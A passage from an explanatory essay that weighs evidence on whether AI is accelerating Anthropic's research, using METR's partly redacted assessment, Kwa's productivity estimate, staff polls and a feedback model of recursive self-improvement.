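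Outsiders cannot check this estimate. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group Says* (2026), he says the details are commercially valuable and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

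That is a reasonable motive, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR does not accept payment for its work, and it was willing to criticise Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

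A calculation Kwa published in July offers a partial check. Anthropic had said that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI didn't help with anything else. Under a standard economic model, each researcher would then get about 2.8 (√8) times as much done. Research also needs computation, so Greenblatt's formula converts this to a 1.8-fold increase in overall speed, close to METR's later result.

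The agreement is encouraging but partly luck. AI tends to write longer code than people do for the same purpose. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, each researcher achieves only about 2.1 times as much, and overall research speeds up 1.5-fold. But any help AI gives with tasks other than coding would increase the speedup.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic is at the start of an explosion. In the feedback model, the pace keeps rising as AI improves, while a useful new tool would raise it only once. An increase from one period to the next is consistent with both. Ord warns that even several increases in a row wouldn't prove that an explosion had begun. If *A* grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, *A* would grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity.

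METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computation, experiments or data that would stop progress within 12 months. It is not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But METR was told that AI helps mainly by assisting people, with only some signs that it will soon contribute more on its own. The tasks people still do could therefore slow the research.

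### What rising costs show

A sceptic can argue that the same companies face diminishing returns. They hire more researchers and buy more chips every year, and if steady progress takes ever more of both, each step must be getting harder.

By Tadepalli's figures, research effort grows about 2.4-fold a year while efficiency improves at a roughly steady percentage rate, so research productivity falls by more than half every year. Research productivity in chips fell by only about 7% a year.

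But those same figures give an *r* of 1.07, slightly above the threshold for an explosion. Rising costs show that β is above zero, but the feedback loop stalls only if β is greater than λ. The sceptic is therefore right about the loop only if effort grows faster than the efficiency it produces. If effort had grown threefold a year for the same 2.5-fold gain, for example, *r* would be 0.83 and the loop would slow down. A company's total spending doesn't show whether effort is growing that fast, because it includes the chips that serve customers and higher pay for the same researchers.

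Anthropic's informal staff polls give the sceptic better support. Employees who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive with AI as without it. If that were true, a 12-fold increase in effort would have produced only a 1.9-fold increase in pace. If we ignore how much harder the problems became in the meantime, λ would be about 0.26, and the loop would stall unless β were even lower. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company equally. Kwa's 2.8-fold estimate would put λ at about 0.6.

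Rising costs may matter more if money runs short before AI can do most of the research. If companies stopped adding researchers and AI contributed nothing, a tenfold gain in efficiency would take about nine years instead of two and a half, assuming λ = 1 and *r* = 1.07. To avoid such a slowdown, AI would have to take over the growth in research effort before investors stop paying for it.
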